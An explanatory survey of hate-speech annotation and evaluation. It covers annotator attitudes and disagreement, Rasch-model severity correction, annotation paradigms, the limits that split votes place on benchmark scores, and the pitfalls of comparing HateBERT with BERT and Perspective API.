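More annotators help only if their differences are random. If groups differ systematically, the labels also depend on whom the researchers recruited. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) looked for such differences in two studies of Americans. In the first, 641 people rated how racist and how offensive they found 15 posts, then answered questionnaires about their attitudes. Five posts, such as "Where is white history month?", expressed anti-Black views without swearing. Five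 contained swear words but attacked nobody, and five were in African American English. The table shows significant correlations between annotators' attitudes and their ratings.

| Attitude | Anti-Black posts, rated as racist | Posts with swearing, rated as offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | none |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | none |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.47 | none |
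| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.17 |
| Traditionalism | −0.24 | 0.25 |
| Belief in one correct English | −0.17 | 0.11 |

A correlation of −0.57 means that racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in participants' racism ratings of the anti-Black posts. Gender and race mattered much less. Women gave higher racism ratings than men, but gender accounts for only about 3% of the variation. Black participants gave these posts an average offensiveness rating of 3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.59 from white participants. Balancing annotators by gender and race therefore gives a research team little control over the beliefs that affect its labels.

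The correlation with racist beliefs may be partly circular. The questionnaire measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities, and several of the posts express the same opinions. People who agree with a post are unlikely to call it racist. The correlation could be weaker for slurs and threats.

In the second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post, which is closer to how researchers build a real dataset. People with more racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less racist, but the effect was smaller (coefficient −0.19). Some weakening was likely, because single ratings are noisier than averages over five posts and the researchers had cut each questionnaire to one question. Political leaning, gender and race had no significant effect on the ratings of anti-Black posts. In the first study, the correlations with racism ratings for posts in African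 American English were all below 0.1.

Traditionalists were more lenient than other people about anti-Black posts and stricter about swearing. This is a problem for any method that sums up each annotator in one number, because a single number cannot show that someone is lenient about one kind of post and strict about another.

### Ten questions in place of one

In *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) compare hate speech labels to a weather forecast that offers only "hot" or "cold". They wanted something closer to a thermometer. They described a scale from supportive speech, through neutral and hostile comments, to dehumanization, threats of violence and calls for genocide. They then wrote questions, each covering a different part of the scale.

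The corpus contains 50,070 English comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, annotated by 11,143 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. To find enough hateful comments without keyword sampling, the researchers trained two models on a pilot set of 4,000 comments. One estimated whether a comment mentioned an identity group, and the other estimated how hateful it was. The researchers then sampled heavily from the high-scoring comments but gave every collected comment some chance of selection.

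Annotators first judged a comment's sentiment and recorded which groups it was about. They then judged how respectful it was and whether it insulted, humiliated, attacked or dehumanized the group. They also judged whether it presented the group as inferior, called for violence or supported genocide. Nine of the questions had five possible answers. The tenth, which was directly about whether the comment was hate speech, had three possible answers, including "unclear".

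Some of the scales turned out to be too fine, so the team merged answers where doing so improved the statistical model (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022, *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*). The genocide question, for example, became a yes or no. On the original answers, alpha was below 0.5 for all ten questions. It was highest for the direct question about hate speech, so annotators agreed more about whether something was hate speech than about the components of hate speech. Merging answers raised alpha on every question.

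### The many-facet Rasch model

The Danish statistician Georg Rasch developed the original model for school tests, in which a pupil's chance of a correct answer depends on the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. The many-facet version adds the examiner. In the corpus, the comment takes the place of the pupil and the annotator that of the examiner:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Pₖ is the probability that an annotator chooses answer k to a question, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability that they choose the answer one step less hateful. The left side is therefore the log odds of choosing the more hateful of these two answers.

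The first term, θ, is the hatefulness of the comment, which the researchers want to measure. A higher θ makes harsher answers more likely on every question.

Each question's difficulty, δ, reflects how hateful a comment must be before annotators give harsh answers. The estimates range from −2.62 for sentiment to 3.11 for genocide, with violence at 2.22, and their order broadly matches the one the researchers had planned. The direct question about hate speech is at 0.86, slightly above humiliation (0.63) and dehumanization (0.61).

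The annotator's severity is α. The name is confusing here because a severe annotator is reluctant to call anything hateful, just as a severe examiner is reluctant to give high marks.

Finally, τₖ is the step threshold, the extra difficulty of moving from answer k − 1 to answer k. It allows the gap between "agree" and "strongly agree" to differ from the gap between "neutral" and "agree". A yes-or-no question has only one step, so τ can be set to zero.

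Suppose a comment has a θ of 1. Annotator A has a severity of −1 and annotator B a severity of +1. On the dehumanization question, A's log odds of answering yes are 1 − 0.61 + 1 = 1.39, a probability of 80%. The model gives these probabilities of a yes:

| Question | Annotator A (α = −1) | Annotator B (α = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Does it dehumanize? (δ = 0.61) | 80% | 35% |
| Does it call for violence? (δ = 2.22) | 45% | 10% |

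The percentages are all different, but the log odds of A and B differ by exactly 2 in both rows. Subtracting one annotator's equation from the other's shows why:

(θ − δ − α_A − τₖ) − (θ − δ − α_B − τₖ) = α_B − α_A

The comment, the question and the threshold cancel out. The model can therefore estimate how much two annotators differ in severity by comparing their answers on the same comments, however hateful those comments are. It can then use the annotators' severities to correct the comments' scores. If one comment gets the same answers from annotators like A as another gets from annotators like B, the second gets a higher score because its annotators were less inclined to rate comments as hateful.

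This works only if the annotators are connected through shared comments. If two groups of annotators had each labelled a different half of the comments, adding 1 to every θ in the first half and every α in the first group would leave all the probabilities unchanged. It would be impossible to tell from the data whether those comments were more hateful or those annotators were more inclined to call comments hateful. Kennedy and colleagues therefore gave each comment to four annotators in overlapping batches. Each annotator labelled 26 comments, including six from a common set of 70 reference comments covering the whole scale. The team checked that the result was a single network, with every annotator or comment at most six links from any other.

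### What the correction removes

Kennedy and colleagues report a reliability of 0.94 for both the comment scores and the annotators' severities. They argue that the method makes agreement between annotators unnecessary as a test of quality, because two people with very different severities should give different answers, and quality depends on each being consistent.

Agreement is a poor test by itself. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) found that nine language models annotating this corpus agreed well on the violence question (an alpha of 0.76) but used its five answers in no sensible order.

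Still, the reliability of 0.94 is probably too high. The model treats one person's ten answers about a comment as independent evidence, although someone who dislikes a comment will tend to answer all ten harshly. The answers on violence and genocide correlate at 0.93, so the second question adds little to the first. The scores also did not clearly separate all the levels in the researchers' theory, since reference comments that threatened violence and those that called for genocide had similar average scores.

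The correction also cannot remove a bias that all annotators share, because it measures each annotator's severity relative to the others. If everyone in the pool overlooked a certain kind of insult, the model would give comments containing it low scores. All the annotators lived in the United States, and over 80% identified as white.

A single severity value also fits badly with the results on traditionalists, whose strictness depended on the kind of post. Sachdeva and colleagues cite a similar pattern in this corpus, where annotators were more likely to find elements of hate speech in comments about groups they belonged to. Researchers can add a term to the equation for each combination of annotator group and target group, but the standard score doesn't include these terms. That score is best understood as how hateful a comment seems to an average annotator in this pool.

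A fine-tuned RoBERTa model predicted that score fairly well from the text, with a correlation of 0.84 on comments it had not trained on. Predicting the ten answers first and converting them into a score worked about as well as predicting the score directly, and it lets a moderator see which answers made the score high. The version that predicts the answers also takes the annotator's severity as an input, so researchers can use it to estimate how a strict or lenient reader would answer.

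### Prescriptive and descriptive annotation

Whether researchers should want annotators to agree depends on what the labels are for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive from descriptive annotation. Researchers using the prescriptive approach write down one rule and train annotators to apply it, while those using the descriptive approach ask annotators for their own opinions and record the range.

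Prescriptive annotation makes the most sense for a platform that has to enforce a published policy. Users are entitled to expect the same decision whoever reviews their post, and a classifier trained on annotators' differing personal opinions can't provide that. Anyone can also read and criticise the rules. When annotators disagree, either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines have a gap, and the researchers can fix either problem. But somebody has to choose the rules, and minorities may have no say in them.

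Descriptive annotation makes most sense when researchers want to study people's opinions, or when a platform wants to know how its users would react to a decision. Sap and colleagues could not have found their correlations if they had trained all 641 participants to give the same answers. Descriptive data also preserves minority views that a majority vote would discard, which matters if the minority is the group under attack. But it is expensive, since a reliable picture of opinion on a single post takes dozens of people or more. It also provides no correct answer to check for mistakes against.

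Röttger and colleagues tested the difference on 200 tweets from Davidson and colleagues' dataset. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and each group labelled all the tweets as hateful or not. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two annotators, corrected for chance.

| Instructions | Average agreement between two annotators | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
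| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The third group is the most informative about existing datasets. Its members were told to apply a definition, yet they agreed with each other no more than people giving personal opinions did, and they disagreed about much the same tweets. Ross and colleagues had found the same with Twitter's rule. Datasets whose creators gave crowd workers only a short definition are therefore probably surveys of opinion, with far too few respondents per post to be good ones. Röttger and colleagues call this an undesirable middle ground. The second group's labels were more consistent, but the experiment doesn't show that they were better in any other way, since 20 people can consistently apply a bad rule.

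The Berkeley corpus is mostly descriptive. Its annotators had no rulebook, but the researchers underlined known slurs and explained them in a pop-up note so that unfamiliarity with a word would not be mistaken for an opinion. Each comment's single score averages over the annotators' opinions, but their individual answers are public, so other researchers can use them differently.

### Alternatives to the majority vote

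*Dealing with Disagreements* (2022), by Aida Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, treats predicting each annotator's labels as a separate task. The tasks share one language model, which turns the post into numbers, and each has its own small output layer. Researchers can still take a majority vote over the predicted labels, and the spread of the predictions shows where people would probably disagree. Röttger and colleagues report that such models do better than standard ones even at predicting the majority label, perhaps because they learn from votes that the standard method discards. But these models need many labels from each person. Most annotators in the Berkeley corpus labelled just 26 comments, so a separate output layer for each would have almost no training data. Using severity as an input instead requires fewer labels per person.

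Soft labels are simpler. Researchers train an ordinary classifier on the share of annotators who called a post hateful. If that share is s and the classifier's predicted probability is p, the usual training loss is

Loss = −[s × log p + (1 − s) × log(1 − p)]

The loss is lowest when p equals s. For a post that 60% of annotators find hateful, the classifier learns to predict 0.6. With a majority label, s is 1 for the same post, and the classifier learns to predict 1. But with three annotators, s can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so soft labels from small panels are rough.

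Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, requires developers to state whose opinion they are enforcing. The developer specifies a jury, for example one with half its members from the group under discussion. A system similar to those that recommend films then predicts how people with the jurors' characteristics would judge a post, and from this the jury's verdict. The system pools information from annotators with similar characteristics, so it needs fewer labels from each. The method's weak point is probably its reliance on these characteristics. In Sap and colleagues' first study, race and gender explained little of the variation, so a jury chosen by demographics could miss most of the disagreement about a post.

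Predicting how many annotators will object remains much harder than predicting the majority label. Loftus, Mülthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs and Preference Optimization for Agreement-Aware HateWiC Classification*, tested small Llama 3 models on 3,845 example sentences from Wiktionary. Annotators, usually three per sentence, had judged whether a particular word in it was hateful, and they had disagreed on 1,605 of the sentences. The best model had a macro F1 of 0.76 for the majority label. The best score for predicting whether all, most, few or none of the annotators had objected was 0.31, compared with 0.12 for always answering "none".

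The low score is partly due to chance variation in the target. If 60% of people find a word hateful, all three members of a panel will object 22% of the time, two 43%, one 29% and none 6%. A model given the true figure of 60% would predict "most", meaning two of the three, and be wrong 57% of the time. Researchers would need larger panels to find out how much of the shortfall is due to the models.

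### What split votes do to a benchmark score

The same arithmetic applies to majority labels. If a share s of people find a post hateful, the probability that at least two of three randomly chosen annotators say so is

M = s³ + 3s²(1 − s)

For s = 0.6, M = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648, so the panel agrees with the wider public 65% of the time. Two independent panels give the same label with probability M² + (1 − M)², which is 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54, only slightly above the 0.5 expected from coin tosses.

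| People who find the post hateful | Panel of three says hateful | Two panels agree |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 54% |
| 70% | 78% | 66% |
| 80% | 90% | 81% |
| 90% | 97% | 95% |

Adding annotators makes a panel's majority label more reliable, but only slowly. If 60% of the public would give a post the same label, researchers would need about 65 annotators for the panel's majority to match the public's 95% of the time.

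The effect on a whole benchmark depends on how many posts are contested. In *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?*, Piot, Otero and colleagues (2025) counted 9,133 comments in the Berkeley corpus with exactly three annotators and no "unclear" answers. The annotators were unanimous on 70% of these comments, and a majority of annotators labelled 26% of them as hate speech.

A hypothetical test set with similar figures could contain 2,000 posts: 100 that everyone finds hateful, 1,100 that nobody does, 400 that 60% of people find hateful, and 400 that 40% do. Panels of three would be unanimous on 71% of these posts and would label 25% hateful by majority vote.

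An ideal classifier with exact information about public opinion would flag the 500 posts that most people find hateful. On average, the panels would have labelled only 359 of those 500 hateful, along with 141 posts that the classifier did not flag. Its precision, recall and F1 would all be 0.72. No classifier could do better on average, as long as the panels are random samples of the public. The limit depends on how opinion is distributed across posts. If opinion varied smoothly from post to post (following a beta distribution with the same average and the same rate of unanimous votes), the ideal classifier's F1 would be about 0.79.

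A real classifier can exceed such a limit if the same few people labelled both the training and test posts and the classifier learns their habits. That would raise its score without making it better at recognising what the public finds hateful.

A one-point gain in F1 is very small by comparison. Suppose two classifiers each flag 500 posts in this test set, 450 of them the same. If 60% of people find each of the other 100 posts hateful, the classifiers are equally good. But their F1 scores will differ by a full point or more if the panels happened to label at least five more of one classifier's 50 unshared posts hateful than of the other's. That would happen with about a third of all possible panels. This calculation leaves out the added uncertainty from the choice of posts in the test set.

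Clear instructions raise the limit. At the agreement rates in Röttger and colleagues' experiment, panels of three would be unanimous on about 91% of tweets with detailed guidelines and 61% with none. A one-point difference in score therefore means more on a prescriptive dataset than on a descriptive one of the same size. If a descriptive dataset has enough annotators per post, researchers can avoid the problem by scoring predictions against the share of annotators who object to the post. They can also report results separately for unanimous and split posts to show whether a gain comes from posts with a fairly dependable label.

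### When disagreement is plain error

Some disagreement arises because annotators misread posts, don't know a slur, or rush through the task, rather than because they hold different opinions. In a prescriptive dataset, researchers can check a label against the annotation guidelines. In pilot rounds for *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021) noticed that annotators were marking many pornographic tweets as hateful, and they changed the guidelines.

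For descriptive data, Rahman and colleagues suggest testing whether annotators agree with themselves. They split the task into smaller questions, such as which words are hateful and whom they target, so that an annotator's answers can contradict each other. If the definition of hate speech requires a target, an annotator who calls a tweet hateful but can't identify one has probably made a mistake. An annotator who gives coherent answers that nobody else shares may just have an unusual opinion.

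Some questions are also less a matter of opinion than others. In the Berkeley corpus, agreement (alpha) on which groups a comment was about exceeded 0.60 for every type of group except age, well above agreement on how hateful the comment was. The target of most comments is plain, so an annotator who repeatedly misses it is probably not paying attention.

The Berkeley team used this as one of its checks. It also removed annotators who finished too quickly, whose IP addresses were suspicious, or whose severity was extreme. Another check excluded people whose answers were far more or far less random than the Rasch model predicts. Together the checks removed 24% of the annotators and left 39,565 comments.

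Most of these people were probably careless, but the last test can't distinguish carelessness from a consistent outlook that doesn't fit a single scale. An annotator who is lenient about racism and strict about swearing gives answers that appear random under a model with one severity value per person. Giving some annotators the same comments again a few weeks later would help separate the two groups, because people with real opinions should mostly repeat their answers.

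## HateBERT against BERT: what a fair comparison of pretrained models requires

HateBERT is a version of BERT with extra pretraining on comments from Reddit communities that the site had banned. Caselli, Basile and colleagues introduced it in *HateBERT* (2021) and reported that it outperformed BERT on three datasets. One of those gains is small enough to be due to chance, and more recent comparisons have found neither model consistently better. Even though the two models have the same architecture and differ only in pretraining, it is still hard to say whether the specialised one is better.

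### Pretraining on banned communities

BERT was pretrained on Wikipedia and books, where insults and internet slang are rare. Pretraining needs no labels, so researchers can easily train a model further on text of the relevant kind. Other researchers had already done this for biomedical, legal and financial text.

Caselli and colleagues compiled a list of communities that Reddit had banned for offensive, abusive or hateful content, and collected 1.49 million English comments written in them between January 2012 and June 2015. They named this collection RAL-E. They then continued BERT's original training task, predicting hidden words, on about 43 million tokens (roughly, words) from RAL-E. The training made 100 passes over the comments and took 18 days on one graphics processor.

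This training changed how the model fills in the blank in "Women are ___". BERT's top suggestion was "excluded" and HateBERT's was "stupid". But the training comments weren't labelled as hateful or not, and only 17% of them contain a word from the researchers' list of strongly offensive terms.

The collection is also much narrower than its description suggests. About 98% of the comments come from a single community, r/fatpeoplehate, which existed to mock fat people. The EU decision on hate speech does not include body weight among its grounds, so most of the abuse in RAL-E is not hate speech by that definition. Many of the racist communities on the list contributed fewer than 50 comments each. Caselli and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and collected another 1.3 million messages for an extended version.

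HateBERT's extra pretraining exposed it to both social media language and abuse, so comparing it only with BERT can't show that the abusive content caused any improvement. A third model, given the same amount of extra pretraining on ordinary Reddit comments, would separate the two effects.

### Results on three datasets

Caselli and colleagues fine-tuned HateBERT and BERT five times each on three collections of tweets. OffensEval 2019 is the competition version of OLID, which counts any profanity as offensive. AbusEval has the same tweets but narrower labels that exclude untargeted swearing. HatEval is the SemEval 2019 collection about women and migrants. The scores are macro F1 averaged over the five runs, with the standard deviation.

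| Dataset | Test tweets | BERT | HateBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval 2019 | 860 (240 offensive) | 0.803 ± 0.006 | 0.809 ± 0.008 |
| AbusEval | 860 (178 abusive) | 0.727 ± 0.008 | 0.765 ± 0.006 |
| HatEval | 3,000 (1,252 hateful) | 0.480 ± 0.008 | 0.516 ± 0.007 |

The figures in the table are from the version Caselli and colleagues published in August 2021. Some secondary listings give different scores for AbusEval, which may come from the preprint versions posted in October 2020 and February 2021.

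With five runs per model, the standard error of the difference between HateBERT and BERT is about 0.0045 on each dataset. HateBERT's lead on OffensEval is only 1.3 times that, so it could easily be due to chance. On AbusEval and HatEval, its lead is about eight times the standard error, far too large to be explained by random variation between training runs.

Although HateBERT did better than BERT on HatEval, neither classifier was usable. BERT's F1 on the hateful class was 0.633, which together with its macro F1 implies that it flagged about 98% of the hateful tweets and 80% of the others. The same calculation for HateBERT gives 98% and 76%. Both models were therefore less accurate (roughly 53% and 55%) than a program that never flags anything, which would be right 58% of the time. The best entry in the original competition had a macro F1 of 0.651.

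Caselli and colleagues also ran cross-dataset tests, which they call tests of portability.

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | BERT | HateBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | AbusEval | 0.726 | 0.750 |
| AbusEval | OffensEval | 0.710 | 0.713 |
| OffensEval | HatEval | 0.545 | 0.547 |
| AbusEval | HatEval | 0.611 | 0.624 |
| HatEval | OffensEval | 0.572 | 0.543 |
| HatEval | AbusEval | 0.590 | 0.555 |

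*HateBERT: Retraining BERT for Abusive Language Detection in English* concludes that HateBERT is more portable than BERT, but the evidence is thin. OffensEval and AbusEval share their tweets, so the first two rows of results test a change of labels, not text. HateBERT scores 0.2 and 1.3 points higher than BERT in two of the other four rows, and 2.9 and 3.5 points lower in the remaining two. Each score also comes from only the best of five models, so the differences can't be compared with the variation between models.

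HateBERT's two losses to BERT may have more to do with HatEval than with HateBERT. Both models did much better on HatEval's test tweets after training on AbusEval than after training on HatEval, which suggests that HatEval's training tweets don't represent its test tweets well.

### HateBERT without fine-tuning

Caselli and colleagues' *hateBERT* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists the model as "fill-mask". It can predict missing words, but it has no output layer trained to classify posts. To use it as a baseline, researchers must add that layer and fine-tune the model.

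This step is easy to miss. Standard software will load HateBERT as a classifier anyway, filling the missing layer with random numbers and usually printing a warning. The labels it then produces have nothing to do with hate speech, and it may give nearly every post the same one. If a program always predicts a class that makes up a share p of the test set, its precision on that class is p, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). F1 on the other class is zero, so with two classes

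Macro F1 = p / (1 + p)

On OffensEval, where 620 of the 860 test tweets are not offensive, labeling every tweet as not offensive gives a macro F1 of 0.419. Almost any trained classifier would beat that score by a wide margin, and a paper could mistakenly report the margin as an improvement over HateBERT.

Caselli and colleagues offer fine-tuned versions separately, but using one of these on a different dataset is a milder form of the same mistake. HateBERT scored 0.765 on AbusEval after fine-tuning on AbusEval and 0.555 after fine-tuning on HatEval. Another model fine-tuned on AbusEval would start with a 21-point advantage over the HatEval version because of its training data. Researchers therefore need to fine-tune HateBERT themselves, on the same data as the model they compare it with.

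### The same training data and the same labels

Training every model on the same posts prevents researchers from crediting a model with the benefits of its data. Comparisons of training sets of the same size show how large those benefits can be. Tables that put a new score next to scores from other papers often lack this control. *A Three-Layer LoRA-Tuned BERTweet Framework* (2025) lists its own macro F1 of 0.85 alongside 0.80 for a BERT model and 0.89 for a much larger one. The listed shares of hateful posts are 33%, 20% and 43% respectively, so the scores probably come from different test sets.

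Comparisons of ready-made detectors have the same problem. In *PersonaHate*, a RoBERTa detector from Cardiff had an F1 of 0.908 on Davidson and colleagues' tweet dataset, compared with 0.758 for Meta's Llama Guard 3. On HateXplain, Llama Guard 3 scored higher, with 0.799 against 0.717. The two detectors were trained on different data, so neither result shows which underlying model is better.

A shared definition prevents a different error, which is mistaking a better match with the labels for a better model. OffensEval and AbusEval have the same training and test tweets and differ only in their labels. Caselli and colleagues used the same settings for both, yet HateBERT's lead over BERT is 0.6 points on OffensEval and 3.8 on AbusEval.

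Definitions also affect models that work from instructions. *To Jev or Not?* (2026) reports how macro F1 changed when seven models received a general definition of hate speech. One small model lost 8.3 points on Vidgen and colleagues' dynamic dataset and gained 11.0 on HateXplain.

In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuned models learn the labelling habits of one dataset. In their alternative, a language model answers ten yes-or-no questions about a post, such as whether it targets a protected group, and a simple decision tree turns the answers into a label. This method did worse than fine-tuned models on the original dataset but held up better on others, as one would expect if part of a fine-tuned model's score comes from matching a particular definition of hate speech.

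### Equal tuning

Tuning means trying different settings and keeping the best ones. The settings include the learning rate (how far each error adjusts the model), the number of passes over the data and the size of the output layer. If researchers tune only their own model, some of its lead will come from the tuning.

Caselli and colleagues used identical settings for BERT and HateBERT. This rules out favouritism, but a setting can still happen to suit one model better. Masud, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Critical Learning Dynamics of PLMs for Hate Speech Detection*, froze both models, so that only the output layer could learn, and tried output layers of three sizes. These are average macro F1 scores over three runs on OLID:

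| Output layer | BERT | HateBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.662 | 0.652 |
| Medium | 0.709 | 0.718 |
| Complex | 0.690 | 0.727 |

Testing only the simple layer would put BERT slightly ahead, while testing only the complex layer would put HateBERT almost four points ahead. Equal tuning means giving each model the same number of attempts and comparing the best setting for each.

The choice of layers to train matters even more. BERT and HateBERT each have twelve layers, and Masud and colleagues trained one at a time along with the output layer. On HateXplain, HateBERT's macro F1 ranged from 0.638 to 0.766 depending on the layer and the run, and BERT's from 0.639 to 0.766. The two models' best and worst scores were nearly identical, but comparing one model's best score with the other's worst would produce a gap of almost 13 points.

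Bad settings can also make training fail outright. In another experiment, Masud and colleagues divided the twelve layers into four groups and either froze one group or trained only that group. On Davidson and colleagues' tweets, 36 of the 96 runs have a macro F1 of exactly 0.454. With hate speech and offensive language merged, about 83.2% of these tweets count as hateful, so labelling every tweet hateful would give a macro F1 of 0.832 / 1.832 = 0.454. These runs almost certainly did that. The runs at 0.419 on OLID are also consistent with giving every tweet the same label.

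The likely cause of the 36 failures is the learning rate of 0.001, a hundred times the rate Caselli and colleagues used. All but one of the failures are in the same half of the experiment. The column labels suggest that only three layers were trainable in that half, but the written discussion makes sense only if nine were. Nine trainable layers would also explain why the failures are concentrated there, since a high learning rate does more damage when more of the model can change.

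HateBERT failed in 11 of 24 runs on this dataset, and BERT failed in 6 of 24. Averaging all the runs would therefore make BERT look much better, although nearly all the successful runs of both models scored between 0.90 and 0.94. Researchers can catch such failures by calculating the score of a constant prediction and checking for runs that match it.

### Several random seeds

A random seed is a number that sets the random parts of training, such as the starting values of the output layer and the order of the posts. Running each model with several seeds makes researchers less likely to mistake a lucky run for a better model.

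Masud and colleagues took five copies of BERT that other researchers had pretrained with different seeds, froze them, and trained an output layer on each with three more seeds. The 15 runs differed only in their random seeds, but macro F1 ranged from 0.647 to 0.731 on OLID, which has 860 test tweets. On ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset with more than 60,000 test texts, it ranged only from 0.767 to 0.771.

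Seeds mattered less in Caselli and colleagues' experiments, where the standard deviation was around 0.007. Even so, if two equally good models with that spread were each run once, their scores would differ by 0.01 or more about 30% of the time. Masud and colleagues recommend averaging over more than one seed, but readers also need the spread to judge whether a gap could be due to chance.

### An untouched test set

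Researchers who choose among runs and settings by test scores instead of development scores select for luck on the test set. If 36 runs of a model differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the best will on average score about 1.5 points above the mean. A team that reports the best of 36 test scores for its own model and a single score for the baseline can therefore expect a 1.5-point lead even if its model is no better.

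In the single-layer experiment, Masud and colleagues' best scores for each model are the highest from 36 runs, with three seeds for each of twelve layers. Every model had the same number of runs, so the comparison between models is reasonably fair, but the individual scores are probably too high.

Even a careful comparison can fail to keep its test set untouched. *From BERT to Qwen* (2025) compares several models on identical splits with five seeds, which is better than most studies do, but the researchers monitored scores on the supposedly untouched validation posts during fine-tuning. Any decision they based on those scores, such as when to stop training, would make the final result too favourable.

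### A significance test

Averaging over seeds doesn't remove the effect of chance in which posts ended up in the test set, because every run is tested on the same posts. McNemar's test accounts for this chance when two classifiers are tested on the same posts. It uses only the posts that one classifier gets right and the other gets wrong, since the rest don't favour either classifier.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that two models classify 860 tweets, the size of the OffensEval test set. On 60 of the tweets exactly one model is right: model A on 36 and model B on 24. The test statistic is

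(36 − 24)² / (36 + 24) = 144 / 60 = 2.4

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.12. If the models were equally good, each of the 60 tweets would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would be fairly common. (An exact calculation puts the probability at about 0.155.) Model A is ahead by 12 tweets, or 1.4 percentage points of accuracy, but this is not enough to establish that it is better. It doesn't show that the models are equally good either.

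With 60 disagreements, A would need to win by at least 38 to 22, a lead of 1.9 points, to reach the conventional threshold of p < 0.05. A 1.4-point lead would reach that threshold with a test set of about 1,380 tweets if the models disagreed at the same rate.

McNemar's test requires both models' predictions for each post, which most papers don't publish, and it compares only accuracy. For macro F1, researchers can draw thousands of random samples from the test posts, with replacement, and check how often the better model's lead disappears. Neither method accounts for random variation between training runs, so a careful comparison also trains each model with several random seeds.

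### A strong general model as a second baseline

Beating BERT shows only that a specialised model is better than a general model from 2018. A newer general model might do as well or better, and including one keeps researchers from attributing a gain to specialised pretraining when a general model could achieve it too.

BERTweet, which was pretrained on 850 million tweets not selected for abuse, is an obvious model to compare with HateBERT. In Masud and colleagues' single-layer experiment, BERTweet's best score was the highest on six of the seven datasets, and HateBERT's was the highest only on Waseem and Hovy's. HateBERT's best score was never more than 1.4 points above BERT's. This suggests that exposure to social media language accounts for much of HateBERT's gains over BERT. However, most of the datasets come at least partly from Twitter, which favours BERTweet.

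Masud and colleagues also state that BERTweet beats HateBERT when both models are frozen, but in their detailed scores HateBERT scores higher in nearly every run. BERTweet seems to need some training of its own layers to do well, so its advantage depends on how researchers fine-tune it. The paper's advice to report BERTweet results alongside HateBERT's is still sensible.

### HateBERT in comparisons from 2025 and 2026

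The most direct recent comparison is by Muhamad and Sari (2026), in *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability*. They fine-tuned BERT and HateBERT with the same settings and four seeds on two datasets. The Implicit Hate Corpus contains tweets from American extremist groups, and SBIC contains social media posts annotated for offensiveness and social bias. They then tested each model on both datasets and on the dynamic dataset. These are the macro F1 scores with ordinary fine-tuning:

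| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | BERT | HateBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Implicit Hate Corpus | 0.777 | 0.765 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | SBIC | 0.569 | 0.588 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Dynamic dataset | 0.533 | 0.548 |
| SBIC | SBIC | 0.837 | 0.841 |
| SBIC | Implicit Hate Corpus | 0.597 | 0.590 |
| SBIC | Dynamic dataset | 0.603 | 0.602 |

BERT and HateBERT each score higher on three of the six tests, and HateBERT's average is 0.3 points higher. The training method made more difference. SharedCon trains a model to represent posts in similar ways when they have the same label and similar meanings. It raised BERT's score by 8.3 points, from 0.569 to 0.652, when the model was trained on the Implicit Hate Corpus and tested on SBIC. Switching to HateBERT raised the score by only 1.9 points.

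HateBERT did benefit more from some methods. With Muhamad and Sari's own method, it scored 0.650 on the same test, compared with 0.614 for BERT. In the opposite direction, from SBIC to the Implicit Hate Corpus, BERT scored higher, with 0.618 to HateBERT's 0.606. These results are for implicit hate, and comments from r/fatpeoplehate may be particularly poor training data for detecting it. The results therefore don't rule out a larger advantage for HateBERT on open abuse.

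Newer general models are a bigger challenge. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) compares fine-tuned versions of models designed to represent the meaning of any kind of text with earlier specialised methods, several of which used HateBERT. The general models improved on the best earlier macro F1 by up to 1.1 points on the dataset they were trained on and by up to 20.35 points on other datasets. They have 560 million to 7 billion parameters, compared with BERT's 110 million, so size and newer pretraining probably explain much of the gain.

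However, beating BERT doesn't always require a large model. DeBERTa-v3, which beat BERT by about four points in *PersonaHate*, has only 184 million parameters. That lead is slightly bigger than HateBERT's largest lead over BERT in Caselli and colleagues' original tests, even though DeBERTa-v3 wasn't specifically pretrained on abusive text.

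## Perspective API as a baseline and as a measuring instrument

Tuning a baseline properly takes time, so many researchers compare their classifier with a ready-made one. Since 2017 the usual choice has been Perspective API, a free comment-scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit. Researchers have also used it to count toxic posts and check the output of language models for toxicity. Jigsaw will close the service on 31 December 2026, after which nobody will be able to rerun these comparisons and measurements.

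### How the service works and who used it

Perspective API gives a text a score between 0 and 1 for each attribute requested, such as toxicity, insult, threat, profanity or identity attack. It receives no information about the author or the conversation. According to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026), it scores only the first 501 characters, a limit missing from its published documentation. A classifier that processes the whole text therefore has an advantage on long posts.

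By 2021 the service was handling 500 million requests a day, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily*. Its users included the New York Times and Vox Media. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw cites lower demand for a standalone tool as one reason for the closure and says it will not help users migrate.

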